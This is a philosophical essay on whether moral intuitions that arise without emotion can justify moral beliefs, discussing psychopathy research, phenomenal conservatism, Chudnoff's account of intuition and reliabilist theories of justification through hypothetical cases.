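Early results suggested that psychopaths don't properly grasp the difference between moral wrongs and breaches of convention. Most people, from about the age of four, think that hitting another child is more serious than wearing pyjamas to school, and that hitting would still be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. James Blair found in 1995 that imprisoned psychopaths, oddly, rated breaches of convention as just as serious and as independent of authority as moral wrongs. One explanation is that the prisoners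 were trying to show that they knew it was wrong to break rules.

Eyal Aharoni and colleagues designed a study in 2012 to remove this motive. They told prisoners that the community regarded only half of the acts on a list as moral violations, so nobody could make a good impression by condemning everything. Prisoners with higher total scores on the checklist sorted the acts no less accurately than the others. However, higher scores on two parts of the checklist were associated with poorer sorting. One part measures antisocial traits, and the other measures emotional deficits such as lack of guilt and empathy. The result for emotional deficits gives sentimentalists some support.

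Studies of sacrificial dilemmas are just as mixed. Maaike Cima and colleagues found that psychopaths, both in and out of prison, tended like other people to object to physically and directly harming one person for a greater good. Andrea Glenn and colleagues found that psychopaths outside prison did not differ from other people in their moral judgments about direct and indirect harm, even though they showed less activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear and emotional memory. In 2012, Michael Koenigs and colleagues did find a difference between the judgments of psychopathic prisoners and those of other prisoners.

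May concludes that psychopaths probably have some deficit in moral judgment, but that its extent is unclear and emotional deficits aren't the only possible cause. Psychopaths are easily distracted, bad at learning from punishment and deluded about their own importance. A meta-analysis of 20 studies also found that they and people with related disorders have trouble recognising fear and sadness in faces. Anyone with these problems would make mistakes about right and wrong even if emotion played no part in moral judgment. May also suggests that children may need emotions to direct their attention to what matters before they can reason about it. In that case, emotions would be necessary for learning to make moral judgments but not for making them later.

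If May's suggestion is right, someone like Cleo, who has never felt any moral emotion, might miss a stage of learning that other people go through. Her moral intuitions might then be poor, or she might not develop any. Ben could still have perfectly good intuitions. So a person could accept that unemotional intuitions occur in the first two senses and still doubt that they occur in the third.

Glenn's result is probably the best evidence for unemotional moral judgment, since her participants gave normal answers with reduced activity in a brain region that matters for emotion. But reduced activity doesn't show that they felt nothing, and Kauppinen thinks that very few people, even among psychopaths, lack every moral sentiment. We also can't tell from the answers how the acts *seemed* to the participants. Aharoni, for example, asked prisoners to pick out what the community regards as moral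 violations. A prisoner could do that well by remembering what other people condemn, even if none of the acts struck him as wrong.

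## If a moral claim seems true without any feeling, is that a reason to believe it?

Suppose Ben describes his own state correctly. He is calm, he finds no annoyance when he looks for it, and yet it strikes him that the man who stayed in bed acted wrongly. The shortest argument that this gives Ben a reason to believe it relies on phenomenal conservatism:

1. If a claim seems true to someone, she has some justification for believing it, unless something defeats that justification.
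2. Some moral intuitions without affect are states in which a moral claim seems true.
3. So those intuitions give some justification for believing the claims, unless something defeats it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject phenomenal conservatism or deny that calm states like Ben's are seemings.

### What the principle says

In *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007), Huemer holds that if it seems to a person that p, and she has no defeaters, she "thereby has at least some degree of justification for believing that p". He added "at least some degree" because a weak and wavering appearance shouldn't be enough to justify a belief fully. The word "thereby" makes the claim bold, because it means the appearance itself justifies her belief, even if she doesn't know where it came from or whether her appearances are usually accurate.

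Huemer defines an ethical intuition as an intuition whose content is evaluative. His examples in *Moral Knowledge* include the claims that enjoyment is better than suffering and that courage, benevolence and honesty are virtues. He excludes "abortion is wrong" and "the United States should not have gone to war in Iraq in 2003". These seem true to some people only because of other things they believe, for example about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

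Neither the principle nor the definition mentions emotion, so Ben's calm doesn't disqualify his intuition, and Ana's indignation doesn't disqualify hers. Bedke points out that Kauppinen, who thinks substantive moral intuitions consist of emotions, also thinks they provide prima facie justification, as other appearances do. So Kauppinen and Huemer disagree about what an intuition is, but both think that a claim's appearing true supports believing it. Phenomenal conservatism therefore can't show that calm intuitions are better than emotional ones. It might even favour Ana, because Huemer thinks that a claim which seems more clearly true has more justification, and indignation may well make the man's wrongdoing seem clearer to her than it does to Ben.

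### Huemer's self-defeat argument

Huemer thinks we should accept the principle because it seems right, and he also argues that rejecting it is self-defeating.

Huemer starts from the observation that, leaving aside self-deception and leaps of faith, we believe things because they seem true to us or because they follow from things that seem true. He adds that a belief is justified only if what it is based on is a source of justification. In his example, Henry understands the arguments for evolution but stubbornly refuses to accept it, until his tarot reader tells him it is true and he believes her. Henry has good reasons available to him, but his belief is unjustified because it is based on the tarot reading.

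If appearances are not a source of justification, then nearly all our beliefs are unjustified, because nearly all of them rest on appearances. This includes the critic's belief that phenomenal conservatism is false, which she presumably holds because the principle seems wrong to her or clashes with something else that seems right. Huemer admits that this doesn't directly prove the principle, but he says that the proof needs only one more assumption, that some belief is justified to some extent.

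That last step doesn't follow, because the argument gives good reason to think only that *some* appearances justify beliefs, while phenomenal conservatism is the view that they all do. The philosopher Laurence BonJour, for instance, accepts intuitions and introspection as sources of justification but rejects sensory experience. Someone else might accept perception and mathematical intuition but reject moral intuition, and she could argue for her position without relying on any moral intuitions.

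Huemer replies that the critic must name a difference between the appearances she trusts and the ones she doesn't that matters to justification. She can't just exempt the appearances that support her own theory. The difference must also help explain why people hold their beliefs. BonJour thinks that an intuition justifies a belief only if the claim seems necessary. But according to Huemer, people believe that 1 + 2 = 3 because it seems true, and they would still believe it if they had no concept of necessity. If only the seeming necessity could justify the belief, these people would be like Henry, who has a good reason available but doesn't base his belief on it.

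Peter Markie has a convincing answer to this second reply, which Huemer reports in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*. An appearance may need background conditions to justify a belief, even though the belief isn't based on those conditions. A match needs oxygen to light, but we still say that striking it lit it. Huemer's own principle already includes a condition like this, because it applies only when there are no defeaters. Ben bases his belief that the man acted wrongly on how things seem to him, not on his lack of defeaters, but that lack is what allows the seeming to justify his belief. Once we allow one such condition, we can't rule out others just because people don't base their beliefs on them. A reliabilist could add that the appearance must come from a reliable process, and a critic of moral intuition could add a different condition.

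So the self-defeat argument doesn't establish the principle in full. Cowan (2012), in *Intuition, Perception and Emotion*, reaches a similar conclusion about ethics. He says contemporary intuitionists defend moral intuition through "innocence by association" with sources of justification that people already accept. He argues that those who think of intuitions as seemings can't rely on phenomenal conservatism alone, and need some further reason to think that seemings with substantive moral content justify beliefs.

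Huemer would answer that the critic needs a further reason. Nearly everyone trusts the intuition that nothing can be completely red and completely blue at the same time, so it looks arbitrary not to trust an equally clear moral intuition. A critic may say that we can't check moral intuitions without relying on other moral intuitions, whereas we can check whether a table is real by touching it. But touching the table only helps if we trust touch, and any check, including the critic's, has to take some appearance for granted. So the need for independent checking can't by itself disqualify moral intuitions, though this doesn't show that they are as good as appearances we can check against several other senses.

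Some phenomenal conservatives also hold that every justified belief ultimately rests on appearances. *The problem of mutual defeat in strong phenomenal conservatism* (2026) argues that this strong version can't avoid a problem of mutual defeat without admitting justified beliefs that have some other basis, and recommends a weaker version. The argument about Ben doesn't depend on the strong version, because it only requires seemings to be one source of justification.

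Another argument for the principle doesn't depend on self-defeat. Suppose Cleo came to find promise-breaking wrong by noticing what it does to people, but a tutor trained her to find whistling wrong because he disliked it. She has forgotten both histories, and the two acts now strike her as wrong in the same way. If only the first seeming justifies a belief, Cleo apparently ought to condemn promise-breaking and withhold judgment about whistling. But this combination would make no sense to her, since she sees no relevant difference between the two acts. Huemer thinks it would be irrational. He may be right about what is rational for Cleo to do, but many people will still think that one of her beliefs is better supported than the other. Cases in which a seeming has a bad source challenge the principle on this point.

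### The gold prospector

In Markie's best-known case, two people are prospecting for gold. One has learnt to recognise gold on sight. The other hasn't, but badly wants to find some. They look at the same gold pebble, and it seems to each of them to be gold, to the expert because of skill and to the novice because of wishful thinking. Phenomenal conservatism implies that both have prima facie justification for believing that the pebble is gold, but Markie thinks that wishful thinking surely can't give the novice as much justification as the expert.

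The only problem with the novice's belief seems to be its bad source. The belief is true, because the pebble really is gold. He would have an undercutting defeater if he knew how his desire was affecting him, but he has no idea.

Matthew McGrath (2013), in *Phenomenal Conservatism and Cognitive Penetration*, considers that a phenomenal conservative might look harder for a defeater, or say that the novice's belief is reasonable for him to hold even though it lacks some other good quality. (Hutton's critic is a different McGrath, Sarah.) He thinks these responses deal with many of the cases but not all of them, and concludes that the principle as it stands is false. He suggests restricting it to "receptive" seemings, which don't arise from the person's other mental states in something like the way a conclusion arises from premises. In one of his cases, which comes from Susanna Siegel, Jill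 believes without good reason that Jack is angry, and so his face looks angry to her. If she then cites his angry face as evidence, her evidence depends on the belief it is meant to support.

Defenders of the original principle can still reply that it guarantees only *some* justification. Perhaps the novice has a little and the expert has much more, because the expert knows that he is good at spotting gold. But if the expert forgot his training and no longer knew he had this skill, he and an equally confident novice would have the same appearances and no other relevant evidence. The expert's belief still seems better supported.

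Moral seemings can go wrong in a similar way. Evans (2020), in *Worldviews, Moral Seemings, and Moral Epistemology*, describes someone who grew up in a racist society and learnt to see people of another race as untrustworthy and immoral. He later realises that this is wrong. They may still seem that way to him, but he discounts the appearance because he knows it comes from cultural bias. Phenomenal conservatism gives the right result in this part of the case, since what he has learnt is an undercutting defeater.

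The problem is that if nothing in his surroundings gave him a reason for doubt before he learnt it, the principle implies that he had some justification during those years for thinking badly of people because of their race. Evans makes intuitionism more modest by saying that moral seemings offer only some support, which may be too weak to justify a judgment even prima facie. The man would then have less support for his belief, but he would still have some, because a prejudice can make things seem very clear.

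Evans uses "moral seemings" for responses to particular people and acts. Some of these are perceptions, so they aren't intuitions in the sense used here. But the same upbringing could also make a general claim about people of that race seem true to someone who thinks about it, even without any feeling. A child can absorb a ranking of people without hatred or disgust, as calmly as she learns the order of the months. If Ben's intuition owes nothing to affect, it is free of the sort of wishful thinking that misleads the novice, but it might still come from a bad teacher.

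### Making justification depend on where the seeming came from

The obvious repair is to say that how much a seeming justifies a belief depends partly on how the seeming arose. Besong develops this idea for moral intuitions in *The Prudent Conscience View*. He argues that the standard view is wrong to consider only what a seeming is like for the person who has it, and he gives three cases.

When Dominic was young, he found it self-evident that getting drunk now and then is morally acceptable. Now that he is older, he finds it just as self-evident that drunkenness is a vice. Patricia has an enthusiastic personality. Her friends have persuaded her that killing animals for food is wrong, and this now seems true to her much more strongly than to them. Dr Gustoff and Dr Ferguson teach in the same philosophy department. After years of thought, it seems obvious to Gustoff that people should treat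 the poor, weak and ugly with as much contempt as possible. It seems equally obvious to Ferguson that people should treat them nobly, and neither has any other evidence.

Besong thinks that the older Dominic's belief has better support than the younger one's, that Patricia's excitement adds no support for her belief, and that Ferguson's belief is much better supported than Gustoff's. A view on which support depends only on how clearly and strongly a claim seems true can't account for these judgments.

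According to the Prudent Conscience View, moral seemings come from a faculty that Besong calls the conscience, which works properly to the degree that the person is prudent. He means prudence in the sense of Aristotle and Aquinas, a practical wisdom shown in habitually deliberating, judging and acting well. A person's prudence limits how strongly her moral seemings can justify her beliefs, and within that limit a clear seeming justifies more than a faint or unclear one. Besong doesn't require her to know how prudent she is, so if amnesia made her forget, her seemings would still justify about as much as before.

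A phenomenal conservative can explain away some of the cases. Patricia presumably knows that she gets carried away, so she has reason to discount the strength of her seemings. Gustoff must know that almost everyone disagrees with him, and Huemer himself says that an intuition many people reject is more likely to be mistaken. But if Gustoff had grown up among people who shared his contempt, his belief would still seem just as clearly worse than Ferguson's. This is the same problem as in the case of the racist upbringing, and Besong's view deals with it more naturally than the original principle does.

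Besong keeps most of the original principle's wording. In a footnote, he says that even a completely imprudent person's conscience gives her beliefs some nominal justification, so anyone to whom a moral claim seems true still has at least some justification for believing it. But he gives up the word "thereby", because he thinks a seeming gets its power to justify from the way it was formed, which the person usually can't inspect. Two people could therefore have exactly the same moral experience and differ greatly in how justified they are, though neither could tell. Besong accepts that this means giving up internalism.

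He also gives up an attraction of intuitionism that he thinks its defenders rarely acknowledge. If intuitions justify beliefs just by seeming true, ordinary people are about equally able to know right from wrong, often fairly easily. But moral knowledge takes years to acquire if prudence matters, and some people will have far more of it than others.

The view also gives little practical help in a dispute. Besong says that it would be prudent for Gustoff to defer to Ferguson, whose character is apparently better. But Gustoff has to judge Ferguson's character with the same conscience that leads him to find the poor contemptible, and he might well see Ferguson's kindness as weakness. We are confident that Gustoff is the imprudent one mainly because his claim seems outrageous to *us*. The view could still be true, since facts about who is prudent might determine who is justified even if nobody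 can settle them without using moral intuitions. But someone who wants to know whether to trust her own intuitions will have to start by trusting some of them.

Nothing here counts against Ben. Besong treats excessive emotion as a sign of imprudence, and Ben could be a thoughtful man who has kept his promises for decades. It is less clear whether Cleo is prudent. Besong thinks acting well shapes a person's desires in the right way, which then improves her seemings. If prudence also requires a readiness to feel guilt and indignation, Cleo can't have much of it. But Besong defines prudence as good deliberation, judgment and action, and Cleo might manage those without the feelings.

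### Does it seem wrong to Ben, or is he only inclined to think so?

Even if some version of phenomenal conservatism is true, it helps Ben only if his state is a seeming. Philosophers often say that seemings have a feel, which William Tolhurst, quoted by McGrath, calls "the feel of truth". This needn't be a problem for unemotional intuitions. Most people who think about the claim that nothing can be completely red and completely blue find that it has this feel, but hardly anyone is moved by it. Loev would call the feel of truth a faint emotion, but even he wouldn't call it a moral one. So a moral claim could feel true to Ben even though he feels nothing about the neighbour or the man in bed.

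Kauppinen would say that Ben is merely inclined to believe the claim. But Huemer has good reasons for thinking that inclinations and seemings differ. A person can be inclined to believe that he will go to heaven just because he wants to, without its seeming true. Someone who knows she is about to see an illusion may have no inclination to believe what she sees, but the illusion still appears to her. An appearance can also explain an inclination. Huemer is disposed to believe that there is a white cat on the couch *because* it looks as though there is one. If its looking that way were just his being disposed to believe it, the look couldn't explain the disposition.

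These arguments show that the two states are distinct, but we can't use them to tell which one Ben is in. Elijah Chudnoff's more demanding account of intuition gives us something to look for. He thinks an intuition can justify a belief because of its "presentational phenomenology": the claim seems true to the person, and they also seem to be aware of something that makes it true.

A schoolboy who has often heard that two odd numbers always add up to an even number may find that the claim seems true and have nothing more to say. His sister pictures each odd number as a row of paired dots with one dot left over. When she puts the rows together, the leftover dots form a pair, and she seems to see both that the claim is true and what makes it true. Only her intuition meets Chudnoff's requirement.

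We can imagine Ben's response in either way. Perhaps "wrong" comes to mind as soon as he hears about the broken promise, much as "fifty-six" does when he hears "seven times eight". Nothing about the story stands out to him as the reason. He may be confident, but this looks like a trained inclination. Or perhaps he thinks of the neighbour waiting in her coat, with no other arrangements because the man gave his word, and this strikes him as what makes staying in bed wrong. Here he seems to be aware of what makes the claim true, and the description includes no feeling.

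A sentimentalist will object to the second description. She will agree that Ben can calmly notice that the neighbour was relying on the man, since that is an ordinary fact, but she will say that he must feel at least a little indignation for this fact to strike him as *making the act wrong*. The philosophical arguments left open whether only emotions can present things as good or bad, and Chudnoff's requirement doesn't settle it either. But the requirement does make the question more specific. We can ask Ben whether anything in the story strikes him as the reason the act is wrong, rather than whether the act "seems" wrong, which he may be unable to answer. We can then change that detail to see whether his response changes.

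Some familiar intuitions may do badly on this test. *Moral Knowledge* reports that most people have difficulty explaining why they would turn the trolley but wouldn't kill the healthy patient. They don't need to state a principle, because someone can seem to be aware of what makes an act wrong without having a theory about it. The doctor's *using* the patient might stand out to her as what is wrong, even if she couldn't say why the trolley case is different. But if nothing in the story stands out to her, her verdict is like the schoolboy's.

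Chudnoff's requirement also rules out some seemings with bad sources. If Cleo's tutor taught her that brown shoes are wrong, it is hard to see what, apart from their color, she could seem to be aware of that makes them wrong. The novice prospector, who doesn't know what gold looks like, may not seem to notice anything that marks the pebble as gold. But the requirement doesn't rule out all such seemings. A strong enough wish could make the pebble seem to glint like gold, and a racist may seem to see dishonesty in a stranger's face. Gustoff tells Ferguson that contempt is right because these people are repulsive and deserve it. His intuition apparently meets the requirement, so anyone who denies that it justifies his belief still needs to say something about its source.

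### What an inclination is worth

If Ben is only inclined to believe that the man acted wrongly, phenomenal conservatism doesn't apply, and the inclination seems to give him very little reason to believe it. The person who is inclined to believe in heaven because he wants to go there has no reason to believe in it. It would also be odd if being inclined to believe something could add to the evidence for it. Richard Foley makes this point about the view that merely believing something gives one some justification for it. On that view, someone with almost enough evidence for a claim could believe it anyway, and her belief could then supply the missing justification. Similarly, if inclinations counted as evidence, weak evidence would incline her to believe the claim, and she could then cite the inclination as further evidence.

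Ben can still use his inclination as a premise in an argument. He might reason that he is usually right about promises, that he is inclined to think this broken promise was wrong, and that it therefore probably was. A doctor who has a bad feeling about a patient she can't yet diagnose might reason in the same way. This can be a good argument, but Ben needs grounds for thinking that he is usually right, and his justification is now inferential. Used this way, his inclination can't be the kind of starting point that stops the regress of reasons.

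Ben may also be relying on memory, which is better support than an inclination. Suppose broken promises seemed clearly wrong to him years ago, when he still got indignant about them. He may have kept the belief and its justification after the indignation faded, just as people still know theorems whose proofs they have forgotten. Phenomenal conservatism applies to memory as well as intuition, so if Ben seems to remember that breaking promises is wrong, he has some justification for believing it. But that justification would come from the intuitions he once had with feeling, rather than from an unemotional one.

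Cleo has no past indignation to fall back on, so if it doesn't now seem to her that the man acted wrongly, she has to rely on an argument or on what other people have told her.

### Understanding instead of seeming

Many rationalists have tried to justify moral beliefs without relying on seemings. W. D. Ross thought that the duty to keep one's promises is self-evident, as mathematical axioms are, and Robert Audi gave the idea its standard modern form. As Bedke reports it, a self-evident claim is true, and anyone who adequately understands it is justified in believing it and knows it if she believes it based on that understanding. If moral claims like Ross's are self-evident, Ben and Cleo don't need any particular experience to be justified in believing them, only an understanding of what a promise is and what it means for something to be wrong.

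Self-evident claims don't have to be obvious. One of Audi's examples is that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild. This may sound false until one thinks of a woman who carries her daughter's embryo. Then understanding the claim is enough to see that it is true. A claim can also be self-evident even if there are arguments for it.

It is fairly clear how understanding could justify a belief when the claim is true because of what its words mean. Anyone who understands "vixen" can tell that a vixen is female. Substantive moral claims don't look like this. Someone can deny that we ought to keep promises when breaking them would do slightly more good, as many consequentialists do, and still know exactly what a promise is. Bedke also cites an example from Sarah McGrath. Nearly everyone finds it obvious that it is wrong to encourage children to smoke, but a person could understand this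 claim perfectly and not be justified in believing it. (She might not know that smoking is harmful.)

Audi replies that one concept can contain another even when the claim connecting them isn't true by definition. His example is that the excruciating pain of a burn from a red-hot poker is a moral reason not to burn someone with it. He thinks we can see this just by thinking carefully about what a moral reason is. This is his best kind of example because it is so hard to imagine a sincere and thoughtful person rejecting it. But if we explain moral knowledge in general this way, we have to say that thoughtful people who reject a true moral claim don't fully grasp its concepts. Bedke finds this implausible because such people seem to be making a moral mistake, unlike someone who denies that vixens are female. Cowan also finds serious problems with the idea that understanding Ross's principles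 is enough to justify believing them.

The case is stronger for formal claims. For example, when one thing is better than a second, and the second beats a third, the first must also be better than the third, just as with "bigger than". Someone who denies this might plausibly have misunderstood the word "better". But this doesn't help justify the claim about the man who stayed in bed, which isn't formal.

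The two routes may be less separate than they look. In more recent work, Audi describes adequate understanding as a direct grasp of what makes a claim true, and says that it tends to produce an intuition. Chudnoff's requirement is similar, but he asks only that a person seem to grasp what makes the claim true, which can happen when she doesn't actually grasp it. Sarah McGrath goes further than Audi and suggests that a claim is self-evident just when we can correctly explain why it seems true by saying that it is true. By that standard, Cleo would have to find out whether promise-breaking seems wrong to her *because* it is wrong, and she can't tell that from how it seems.

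## What must an unemotional intuition do to count as a reliable indicator?

Reliabilists are externalists about justification, so they don't think Cleo has to find out whether promise-breaking seems wrong to her *because* it is wrong. It is enough if her intuition is a reliable guide to the truth. So it matters less whether Ben's calm state is a seeming or only an inclination to believe. An inclination that was right often enough could justify his belief, while even a very clear seeming could not if it was no more accurate than a guess.

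### Reliable processes and reliable indicators

According to Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce a high share of true beliefs. Harrison (2021), in *Affective Justification*, gives the example of a person who sees an orange on the table and believes it is there. Her belief is justified because believing what one sees usually leads to the truth. If she had guessed, the same belief would have been unjustified, even though it was true. Goldman's 2008 formulation, which Harrison quotes, also covers claims a person doesn't yet believe. Such a claim is justified for her if she would come to believe it by applying suitable reliable processes she already has to her whole state of mind at the time.

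Other reliabilists start from the state on which a belief rests. David Armstrong compared a person who knows something without inferring it to a good thermometer. A law of nature ensures that when the thermometer reads 20 degrees, the temperature is 20 degrees. Armstrong was explaining knowledge, but William Alston applied a similar idea to justification. He held that a justified belief needs an adequate ground, and that a ground is adequate if it makes the belief objectively likely to be true. Marshall Swain likewise required a person's reasons to be reliable indicators that what she believes is true. Indicator reliability is the probability that a claim is true, given that the state on which the belief rests is present.

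Juan Comesaña's more recent evidentialist reliabilism combines the two ideas. As Harrison reports it, a belief is justified if it rests on some evidence and forming that belief on that evidence is a reliable type of process. When we describe the process this narrowly, its reliability is much the same as the probability that the claim is true given the evidence.

These philosophers were writing about knowledge and belief in general, not unemotional intuitions, but their account is easy to apply to Ben.

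### A worked example

Suppose that an intuition of wrongness arises in Ben for 80% of the wrong acts he considers and for 20% of the permissible ones. If an act strikes him as wrong, how likely is it to be wrong? That depends on how many of the acts are wrong in the first place. If *w* is the share of wrong acts, the answer is

0.8*w* / (0.8*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*)).

The table gives the results for 1,000 acts, assuming that any act that doesn't strike Ben as wrong strikes him as permissible.

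| | Half of the acts are wrong | A tenth of the acts are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong acts that strike him as wrong | 400 | 80 |
| Permissible acts that strike him as wrong | 100 | 180 |
| Chance that an act is wrong if it strikes him as wrong | 80% | about 31% |
| Share of all his verdicts that are true | 80% | 80% |

Ben responds to acts the same way in both columns. But when few acts are wrong, his mistakes about permissible acts outnumber his correct verdicts about wrong ones.

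The right-hand column also shows how process and indicator reliability can differ. If Ben's process is to believe whatever strikes him as true about an act, it is 80% reliable, because he is right about 80 wrong acts and 720 permissible ones. But his intuitions of wrongness are right only 31% of the time, while his intuitions of permissibility are right about 97% of the time. Someone who knew only the 80% figure would trust his intuitions of wrongness far too much. A process reliabilist could avoid this by treating judging acts wrong and judging them permissible as separate processes, but would need a reason to separate them that way.

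Sinhababu gives a similar example about colour in *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions*. He draws a marble from an urn that he knows contains 99 red marbles and one green one, in a room so dim that his colour vision is only 90% reliable. He says that if the marble looks green, he should be less than 90% confident that it is green. If his vision gets each colour right nine times out of ten, he should in fact be only about 8% confident.

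Ben's intuition raises the chance that the act is wrong from 10% to 31%. But the act is still more likely to be permissible, and by Alston's standard Ben doesn't have an adequate ground for believing that it is wrong. On the indicator account, an intuition can therefore count in favour of a belief without justifying it. How far it supports the belief may also depend on where Ben gets his cases, since wrong acts are presumably more common in court reports than in an ordinary day at the office.

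The formula does not include affect. If Ana's indignant intuitions and Cleo's calm ones arose for the same shares of wrong and permissible acts, they would indicate wrongness equally well. Affect would matter only if it changed those shares, for example by making Ana notice more of the wrong acts or condemn more of the permissible ones.

### Claims that could not have been false

The indicator account has a problem if we apply it to one moral claim at a time. Many philosophers think that basic moral truths are necessary, meaning that they could not have been false, like the truths of arithmetic. Suppose it is a necessary truth that breaking a promise out of laziness is wrong. Then its probability is 1 given that it strikes Ben as true, but also given that a coin lands heads or that Ben wishes it were true, so all three would be perfect indicators. Comesaña's principle has the same problem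 if we read it literally, because a person who believes this claim on the evidence of a coin toss will form a true belief every time.

The natural fix is to measure reliability over a range of true and false claims, on which coin tosses would do badly. A pupil who writes that 12 × 12 is 144 has written a necessary truth, but his teacher checks a whole page of sums to find out whether he can multiply. Similarly, to find out whether Ben's intuitions indicate moral truths, we should check how often moral claims of many kinds are true when they seem true to him.

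Harrison uses arithmetic to answer a different worry, that moral properties may not cause anything and so could not make our responses to them reliable. People reliably form true beliefs about prime numbers and square roots, although numbers presumably don't cause those beliefs. She adds that the ordinary features that make something good or bad can affect us even if its goodness or badness cannot. For example, the thought of the neighbour waiting for her lift might affect Ben.

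### Which intuitions should we count?

To measure reliability over a range of claims, we have to choose the range. When Ben condemns the man in bed, he trusts an intuition that is calm and about a promise, so we could measure the reliability of all his intuitions, only his calm ones, or only his calm ones about promises. Suppose that 65% of all his intuitions are true, 80% of his calm ones, and 95% of his calm ones about promises. We still need to know which figure determines whether his belief is justified. If we make the class narrow enough, it will contain only this intuition, and its reliability will be either 100% or zero.

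This is a version of the generality problem, which every form of reliabilism has to deal with. Sinhababu borrows two recent proposals. One, by James Beebe and Samuel Kampa, is to use the broadest class of beliefs that have the same causal structure and a predictable proportion of truths. Similarly, samples of gold have the same atomic structure, so after a few melt at 1,064°C, we can expect the rest to do the same. The other proposal, by Jack Lyons, allows the reliability of a process to vary with conditions. For example, vision is less reliable in the dark and with very small objects.

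On this approach, applying a belief-forming process to a new topic doesn't make it a different process. Sinhababu describes Ed, who knows that wishful thinking has misled him about sports, investing and love. Ed has paid to have his head frozen after his death, and he argues that wishful thinking has never yet misled him on this subject. The argument is obviously bad, and Sinhababu thinks we would have to accept it if each new topic made a new process.

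If he is right, Ben can't claim a reliability of 95% just because his intuition is about a promise. He would have to show that promises differ from other topics in some condition that matters, perhaps because they are simple or he is used to thinking about them. Calm is a more promising way to divide intuitions, since the strength of a feeling could be one of the conditions that affect a process, but it would have to affect how the intuition arises. If Ben's calm verdict comes from his long-standing readiness to be indignant, it may belong in the same class as Ana's, while Cleo's belongs in another. So a researcher who sorted intuitions by asking people how they felt might group states that come from quite different processes.

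### The clairvoyant

Laurence BonJour imagines a man called Norman who is, under normal conditions, a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain matters. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his having it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, though he has no other evidence about this. If reliability were enough for justification, Norman's belief would be justified. Harrison reports that many philosophers, including several sympathetic to externalism, think it isn't.

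BonJour thinks Norman is irresponsible to keep his belief, because Norman knows of no way he could have found out where the President is. Cleo might be in the same position if she has a clear intuition about broken promises and no idea why she should be right about them.

Comesaña's explanation is more favourable to Cleo. He thinks the trouble is that Norman's belief doesn't rest on any evidence. If it seems to Cleo that the man acted wrongly, and seemings count as evidence, she has the evidence Norman lacks. John Greco thinks Norman needs a power that forms a settled part of how he thinks. Clairvoyance would fall short if it gave him only a few beliefs that had little to do with his others, or if he kept those beliefs despite reasons against them. Ben's intuitions about promises have neither problem. He has had many, they fit with what he thinks about lying and borrowing, and he would change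 his mind about the man in bed if he learnt that the neighbour had cancelled.

An intuition can also match the truth by luck. Suppose Ben takes the medicine only on Tuesday evenings, when he listens to a radio programme about swindlers, and doesn't know that it makes everything strike him as wrong. If 95% of the acts on the programme are wrong, then 95% of his intuitions about them are correct. But these intuitions give him no evidence, because each act would have had a 95% chance of being wrong without them. A good indicator has to make the claim more probable than it already was.

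Harrison describes a case that this requirement doesn't exclude. She imagines buying coffee each morning from a randomly chosen shop. Some of the coffee is so strong that it makes her nervous about the day ahead, though she doesn't know the cause. By coincidence, nearly every day she drinks the strong coffee brings something worth being nervous about, such as a high-stakes presentation. Her nervousness therefore correlates with worrying days, but Harrison thinks it can't justify her belief that the day will be worrying. An indicator reliabilist could reply, following Armstrong, that no law connects the coffee with the presentations, so her nervousness isn't really reliable. This is a good reply to the coffee case, but it doesn't help with Norman, whose power could be as regular as a thermometer.

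### The deceived thinker

The evil demon's victims pose the opposite problem for reliabilists, since they seem justified although most of their beliefs are false. Harrison surveys some of the reliabilists' answers. Goldman distinguishes strong justification, which requires that a suitable process formed the belief, from weak justification, which requires only that the person isn't to blame for holding it. On this view, the victims have only weak justification. Lyons accepts that some of their beliefs are unjustified. Umut Baysan suggests that the victims' ways of forming beliefs are still disposed to be reliable, but the demon prevents the disposition from showing, as foam packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking.

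Harrison argues that the demon is less of a problem for beliefs about value than for other beliefs. She assumes that for a snake to be fearsome is for it to merit fear. A victim whose mind is just like ours notices the same fangs and hissing, so the victim could be wrong about what is fearsome only if the demon had changed what merits fear. But then the victim's situation would differ from ours in a way that matters. This argument is incomplete, because the demon can also make the victim see fangs where there are none.

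A similar argument works better for intuitions about described cases. When Ben thinks about the man in bed, it makes no difference whether the man exists. If basic moral truths are necessary, whatever is wrong in the story is also wrong in the demon's world. A victim who had all of Ben's intuitions about such stories would then be right as often as he is. To make her unreliable, the demon would have to give her different intuitions, much as the tutor did with Cleo.

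The hard cases are therefore people whose intuitions are as clear as Ben's but mostly false, like Dr Gustoff, who finds it obvious that the poor deserve contempt. Goldman's distinction fits them fairly well. If Gustoff had grown up among people who all felt as he does, we might not blame him for his belief, but we could still say that he formed it badly.

### Measuring reliability without assuming moral answers

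The 80% and 20% figures were made up. To find the real figures, researchers would apparently have to test people's intuitions on acts that the researchers already knew to be wrong or permissible, and with that knowledge they would have little need for the intuitions.

Researchers can often check non-moral intuitions against known answers. Musschenga (2010), in *The epistemic value of intuitive moral judgements*, describes an experiment by Ap Dijksterhuis in which people chose between four apartments after reading twelve facts about each. Dijksterhuis had made one apartment better than the rest, so he could tell who chose well. Musschenga thinks we could run a moral version if doctors agreed that a donor heart should go to the patient who needs it most. But other moral questions, such as whether to genetically modify animals to produce medicines, have no agreed criteria. Even the donor-heart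 test would only show whether people's intuitions match the doctors' standard, which could be mistaken.

Sinhababu proposes two ways around the problem. One is to check how reliable a process is on nonmoral questions. If the same process also produces moral beliefs, we can expect it to be about as reliable for those. He compares this to trusting Galileo's telescope about the moons of Jupiter, long before anyone could check them in another way, because it had worked on distant things on Earth.

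People are bad at comparing large numbers. They often place a million halfway between a thousand and a billion on a line, when it should be very close to the thousand. Sinhababu suspects that the same weakness affects moral judgments about large harms. When researchers asked people how much they would pay to save seabirds from an oil spill, the median answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. These sums may partly reflect what people can afford, so they are an imperfect measure of what people think the birds' lives are worth. But if Sinhababu is right about the cause, someone who felt no emotion about the birds could misjudge the numbers just as badly.

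Intuitionists can use the same method in their favour. Rational intuition seems to be reliable about mathematics, so if the same process produces moral intuitions, we should expect it to be reliable about morality too. However, the amount of disagreement in ethics is a reason to doubt that the process is the same.

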